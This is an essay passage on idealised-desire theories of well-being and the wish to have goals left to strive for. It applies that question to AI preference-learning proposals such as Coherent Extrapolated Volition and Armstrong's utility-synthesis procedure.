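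Brandt's test is whether a desire would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). In a longer passage quoted by Murphy (1999), he calls a desire irrational if it can't survive clear and repeated judgements about established facts. Curiosity does not easily pass this test. Someone doing a crossword wants to work out seven across, but her desire won't survive reading the solution at the back of the newspaper. A mathematician's desire to settle an unproved conjecture fares better, but only because nobody has established the answer yet.

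Brandt presumably didn't mean to rule out the desire to solve a crossword. He could say that the solution isn't a relevant fact, since the solver isn't making a mistake by not knowing it. But to sort facts this way, he would already have to know what the solver wants to find out for herself.

### What the ideal self wants for itself

The mathematician whose colleague offered her the answer wants to know whether her conjecture is true, and she also wants the struggle of finding out. On the simplest version of idealisation, what is good for her is whatever her ideal self wants for itself. Her ideal self already knows whether the conjecture is true, so it can't want to find out. This leads to the absurd conclusion that finding out isn't good for the actual mathematician.

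The problem also arises for people who don't like to strive. In an article on the forum LessWrong, the user crazy88 and a co-author describe someone who wants to go to a film. It would be good for him to look up the times, but a fully informed version of him already knows them and so doesn't want to look them up. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy, a name Robert Shope introduced in 1978. A theory commits it when it explains a fact by what would happen under certain conditions but overlooks that those conditions would change the fact. The mathematician needs to find out because she doesn't know, and she would no longer have that need if she were idealised, because she would already know.

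The filmgoer loses little, because he wanted the times only so he could see the film, and his ideal self can still want to see it. The mathematician loses a goal she had partly for its own sake.

Giving the ideal self greater abilities can have a similar effect. If it could settle the conjecture in a second, it would have no struggle to look forward to. Idealising can also wrongly add a desire. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose ideal self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving complicated theorems. The ideal self wants a hard problem to work on, but this has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life good.

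A person with full information would still have many unmet goals. Rosa's ideal self could know everything about joints and varnish and still not have a cabinet. Even if it knows it will finish the cabinet on 12 December, the goal is unmet until then, though the outcome is no longer in doubt. Full information would remove only goals of finding something out, and whatever suspense or difficulty the person valued in her other goals.

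The wish for unmet goals can also survive idealisation. If an ideal self knew the answer to every question but still wanted one to work on, it might want to forget something. If the mathematician's good were whatever her ideal self wanted for itself, then, strangely, it would be good for her to forget the answer to her conjecture, even though she has never known the answer.

### What the ideal self would want her to want

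Railton's formula avoids this. He holds that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his present situation with full information and no errors of reasoning. The idealised filmgoer already knows the showtimes, but he can want the actual filmgoer to look them up.

Likewise, the ideal mathematician, who knows whether the conjecture is true, can still want her actual self to want to find out. She can also still want her actual self to want always to have some question left to answer. These wants remain separate, since one is about the conjecture and the other is about having questions. The ideal self can even have a preference about what to do when they conflict, for example by wanting her actual self to turn down her colleague's offer.

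The formula goes wrong, however, if the ideal self has an unusual reason for wanting the person to want something. Suppose the boatbuilder's ideal self wants him to want to finish the boat, because the work keeps him happy, but also wants him never to finish it. The formula implies that finishing the boat is good for him, but his ideal self thinks the opposite. It treats every desire that would be good for him to have as one that would be good for him to satisfy. These can differ, as they did for Millgram's car salesman, who benefited from wanting a moonroof but would not have benefited from having one.

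Railton would be arguing in a circle if he replied that the ideal self has to want the boatbuilder to have the desire because satisfying it would be good, since he is trying to explain what being good for someone is. He could more safely say that the ideal self has to want the actual self both to want the thing and to get it. Finishing the boat would then fail the test, but having an unmet goal could still pass.

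Advice can also reveal the answer. If the ideal self knows that the conjecture is false and wants the mathematician to look for a counterexample, she will learn most of what she wanted to discover as soon as she hears the advice. This is harmless if the formula is only a definition and nobody ever hears the advice, but Shemmer argues that Railton's formula makes sense only if we imagine the actual self learning what the ideal self wants for her.

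Shemmer starts by asking how the actual self would get her new desires. If the ideal self simply wanted her to have them at once, it would want an inexplicable change in her psychology. If it imagined her with all its own information, the two selves would be the same, and the mathematician would again know the answer. He settles on a version in which the ideal self can want her to have a desire only if she could rationally adopt it on learning that her ideal self wanted her to have it.

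This rules out a lot. Suppose a man has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, but his ideal self has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer argues that the man has no good reason to adopt this preference unless vanilla is connected to something he already wants. Shemmer thinks such results clash with our ordinary idea of well-being, and counts them against Railton.

By the same standard, an ideal self that had enjoyed years of research couldn't recommend research to someone with no wish for a challenge, but it could recommend a particular problem to someone who already wanted something to strive for, as a means to what she wants. So on Shemmer's version, the second-order desire matters in its own right, because it makes it reasonable for her to accept advice about new goals.

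### Can anyone be fully informed about striving?

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that the whole approach is unworkable. Rosati has a closely related objection. In Shemmer's summary, a fully informed self would have to know how events seem from the standpoint of every life the person could lead, and occupy conflicting standpoints at once to compare them. Striving is a clear example, because nobody can wonder whether a conjecture is true while knowing that it is. The ideal mathematician might remember wondering, but three years of work may look very different to someone who knows that the proof takes two lines.

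Sobel considers whether amnesia would help. The ideal self would live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all its memories at the end. According to crazy88 and their co-author, he objects that remembering a life in this way may be too unlike living it for a fair judgement, and that the process might drive the ideal self insane. In the mathematician's case, amnesia would let the ideal self experience the question as open, but the ideal self would still have to judge that experience after learning the answer.

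Sobel also worries that the ideal self, used to a much better existence, might conclude that its limited counterpart would be better off dead. Even a milder form of this bias would cause trouble for strivers. An adult may find it hard to see why a child should spend an hour on a twelve-piece jigsaw, and an ideal self might feel the same about the mathematician's conjecture. If it therefore wanted her to be told the answer, it would be discarding her wish to struggle because of its own abilities, not because she had made a mistake.

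According to Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's paper, Rosati holds that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. Someone who hears what her ideal self wants for her may reply that this self is no longer really her. A person who dreads having nothing left to find out has an especially good reason to say so, because her ideal self is in that position.

Sobel also objects that a person's outlook changes, so she has many ideal selves, and they may disagree. crazy88 and their co-author suggest simulating several versions of a person, from different times and with different histories, and letting them vote and trade in a kind of parliament, an idea they take from Nick Bostrom. If ten conjectures interest the mathematician, versions of her who mostly want answers might agree to leave one open in return for the answers to the other nine.

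That is a sensible compromise, and it resembles how the woman with n goals could satisfy n of her n + 1 desires. But the parliament might reach the same agreement whether each member wanted both answers and open questions, or half wanted only answers and half wanted only open questions. The agreement alone wouldn't show that a single person wants both.

One could also refuse to idealise at all. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, prefers to count people's actual desires, both first-order and second-order, provided that they are genuinely attracted to what they want. On this view, the mathematician keeps both of her desires, since there is no ideal self who already knows the answer. The man with the petrol is a harder case, but a defender of a theory like Heathwood's can argue that drinking it would frustrate too many of his other desires. A theory that simply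 adds up satisfactions and frustrations puts both levels into one total, but calculating that total requires a record of the separate desires.

### Extrapolating what people want

Some proposals for AI rely on idealisation because a machine that did exactly what people asked could harm them when their requests rested on false beliefs. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a very powerful AI should first work out what humankind would want under better conditions, and then act where those wishes agreed. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in the sense that matters he wants box B. But if Fred were on a treasure hunt, giving him box B would spoil the hunt.

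Yudkowsky's conditions are that people know more, think faster, are more like the people they wish they were, and have grown up further together. In a comment on crazy88's article, he describes the basic method as modelling how a person makes decisions, replacing her beliefs with the AI's better ones, and running the model again. Someone about to drink bleach would then choose water. But if we add the answer to the mathematician's beliefs and rerun her model, the result won't be a decision to work on the conjecture, so this design, the simpler of the two, discards her goal.

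The condition about the people we wish we were brings in second-order desires. Yudkowsky's Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, so the killing is left out of his volition. As with Frankfurt's unwilling addict, the second-order desire is a reason to discount the first-order one. The same condition could also help to preserve a desire. If the mathematician wishes she were more curious and persistent, her extrapolated self will be. But this is a wish about her character, and someone can be curious and persistent whether or not any of her questions remain unanswered.

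Yudkowsky adds that the AI should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want it to, so it would check whether Fred wants a particular desire included in his volition. Neither answer suits the boatbuilder. If the AI includes his desire to finish the boat, it has a reason to help him finish, which he doesn't want. If it leaves the desire out, it has no reason to make sure he has a boat to work on.

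The clause might be more useful to the mathematician, who could ask the AI to extrapolate her wishes without giving her the answer. She would make this request now, but if the AI consulted a version of her who already knew the answer, that version might see no point in it. Yudkowsky would decide which of Fred's desires to include before asking what kind of AI he wants, but that leaves open whether Fred would have learned more by then.

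The AI might also misread a wish for unmet goals as confusion. Yudkowsky calls it a "muddle" when a person will complain whatever happens, such as someone who won't want a banana if he gets one and will be indignant if he doesn't. He gives muddled wishes less influence. Clara might look muddled, since she would be upset if her son failed his exam and would have nothing left to strive for if both her goals were met. Rosa isn't muddled, because she is happy to finish each piece as long as she has another to make. An AI that considered only a fixed list of goals would miss the difference and might discount Rosa's wish for further goals.

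Combining the wishes of many people could have the opposite effect. Yudkowsky argues that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Rival fans' wishes for their own teams to win the league would also cancel out, but their wishes for an open contest would add up. The procedure might therefore keep a shared wish to have something to strive for and discard the goals people strive for.

Yudkowsky comes closest to protecting unmet goals when he discusses restraint. He guesses that people would want the AI to provide emergency help and leave humanity's work to humanity. He also thinks people should invent their own philosophies instead of asking their extrapolated volitions for answers. But these are guesses about what the procedure would recommend, and he deliberately keeps such guesses out of its starting rules. He also calls the essay obsolete in its own text, so it is better read as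 an early sketch than a finished design.

### Turning desires about desires into weights

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a more detailed procedure. It would combine a person's preferences at a given time into a utility function, which gives each possible world a score. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple imaginary agent whose preferences are contradictory and incomplete.

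Armstrong starts with partial preferences, which are comparisons people make in their minds between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Short hypothetical questions can elicit more of them. The procedure weights each partial preference, groups similar ones, extends them to cover all possible worlds and adds them up. It corrects preferences that depend on false beliefs, but it doesn't construct a person who knows everything, so the mathematician can remain curious.

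The procedure treats preferences about preferences, or meta-preferences, differently. The standard kind endorses or rejects a lower-level preference. The procedure combines these meta-preferences and uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences below. They don't automatically override those preferences, because a vague wish to be consistent shouldn't outweigh someone's strong love for a particular person. Once they have changed the weights, they don't remain as a separate layer in the final function.

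This procedure can lose Rosa's wish to have things to make. Suppose it starts by giving her 4 points for each of three finished pieces. If it interprets that wish as an endorsement of her furniture goals, it might raise each weight to 6. Finishing all three would then be worth 18 points and finishing two 12, so the AI would favour finishing everything more strongly than before. If the procedure lowered the weights to 2 instead, finishing all three would still be best, by 6 points to 4. As long as the weights are positive and the procedure simply adds them, no adjustment of this kind can make it best to leave something unfinished.

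The procedure has to add something new to represent her wish. Armstrong's utility functions can refer to a person's own state and history and to the rest of the world, and he allows for preferences about one's identity and about how one achieves things. Rosa could therefore have a separate preference, worth 8 points, for being someone with an open goal. This gives the right scores but merges her second-order desire into the sum. Since Hugo's small showroom can produce the same ranking, the AI would also need to keep a record of the partial preferences and how it combined them to determine why Rosa has that ranking.

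Armstrong also requires meta-preferences to form an order in which each refers only to preferences below it. This rule allows Clara's D₁, her wish for an unmet first-order goal, but excludes D, which can apply to itself. He treats self-referential preferences as an unsolved problem.

Armstrong would also usually give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, because people's ideas may not apply in circumstances that are too unfamiliar. Many people notice that they want something left to strive for when they consider having every goal met, which is an extremely unfamiliar situation, so this rule makes their wish count for less. The caution is reasonable, since people may be wrong about how they would feel. But Rosa can also express the wish by describing how she feels at the end of an ordinary project, and the procedure should give that answer more weight.

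*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises this general approach. It argues that preferences don't capture the full meaning of people's values, and that utility functions ignore the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured on a common scale. If Rosa has no definite number of chairs she would exchange for having something left to make, any score would be more precise than her wants are. Keeping the two wants separate would avoid this, but the AI would still need a way to decide what to do when they conflict.

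Another criticism is that people don't just want to be told what their ideal selves would want. *On the limits of idealized values* denies that idealised values can be a privileged standard that people should always try to approximate, and says "you must actively create yourself". Armstrong expects that people would almost inevitably object if an AI told them what they really preferred. They might accept the content and still dislike having it imposed on them. They want to work out for themselves how to live, much as the mathematician wants to settle her conjecture herself.

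### What a climber's behaviour doesn't show

Suppose an AI watches a climber train for months, study maps and set off up a mountain. It concludes that she wants to reach the summit and offers her a helicopter ride. The inference is reasonable and the ride would satisfy that desire, but she may be dismayed by the offer.

*Ultra-simplified research agenda* argues that an AI needs a human theory of mind to infer what people want from what they do, because any action depends on what someone wants, what she believes and how well she reasons. If the climber refuses the helicopter, she may want to climb, or she may want only to reach the top and be foolishly afraid of flying.

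Heathwood's distinction adds a further difficulty, because someone can be disposed to get a thing without finding it appealing. He discusses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees, for no reason he can give. His behaviour suggests that he wants the radios on, but not that having them on is good for him. A climber who felt driven up mountains in the same way would behave much like one who loved climbing them.

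Even if we set aside mistakes and compulsions, three climbers might look the same on the way up. Ada wants to be at the summit and is walking because she knows no other way to get there. Bea wants to climb this mountain on her own feet. Cleo wants that too, and also wants always to have some goal she hasn't reached. We could begin to tell them apart by offering them different kinds of help.

| Offer | Ada | Bea | Cleo |
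|---|---|---|---|
| A weather forecast | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| A helicopter to the summit | accepts | refuses | refuses |
| Help finding a new ambition after the climb | may refuse | may refuse | accepts |

If a climber refuses the helicopter, that is good evidence that they don't share Ada's attitude, especially if they aren't afraid of flying and would accept a lift back down. But it doesn't show that they have a second-order desire. Bea's desire is about climbing a mountain, not about her desires, and reaching the summit on foot would satisfy it completely. An AI that learned to withhold shortcuts might therefore help Bea perfectly and still leave Cleo with nothing to strive for.

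The mathematician could similarly show what she wants by choosing among the answer, a hint and an offer to check her proof. If she refuses the answer but accepts a hint, she probably wants to do at least some of the work herself. To learn whether she wants to always have an open question, the AI would need to ask her or see what she does after solving this one.

People's statements about their wishes can distinguish cases that look alike from the outside. Cleo, for example, can say that she hopes never to run out of goals. But people sometimes say such things because they sound admirable, and, as Armstrong points out, asking about a preference can create it. Someone who has never thought about climbing her last mountain may decide when asked that the idea is sad.

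Bertram's fan would be even harder to interpret. He cheers for every goal, so an AI that could influence referees might conclude that it should fix the matches. If he told it not to, he might only be objecting to cheating. The AI would learn more by asking whether he would like his team to become so good that it won every match fairly.

The best evidence about Cleo would come from a change in what she wants. Suppose an injury ends her climbing, and over the next year she loses interest in mountains. One counsellor offers to help her feel content without any ambitions, and another to help her find a new one, whatever it may be. Her old desire to climb gives her no reason to prefer either offer. If she chooses to look for a new ambition, she may just be afraid of boredom. But if she chooses this while believing she would be perfectly happy and never bored without ambitions, she probably wants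 to have something to strive for, at least partly for its own sake.
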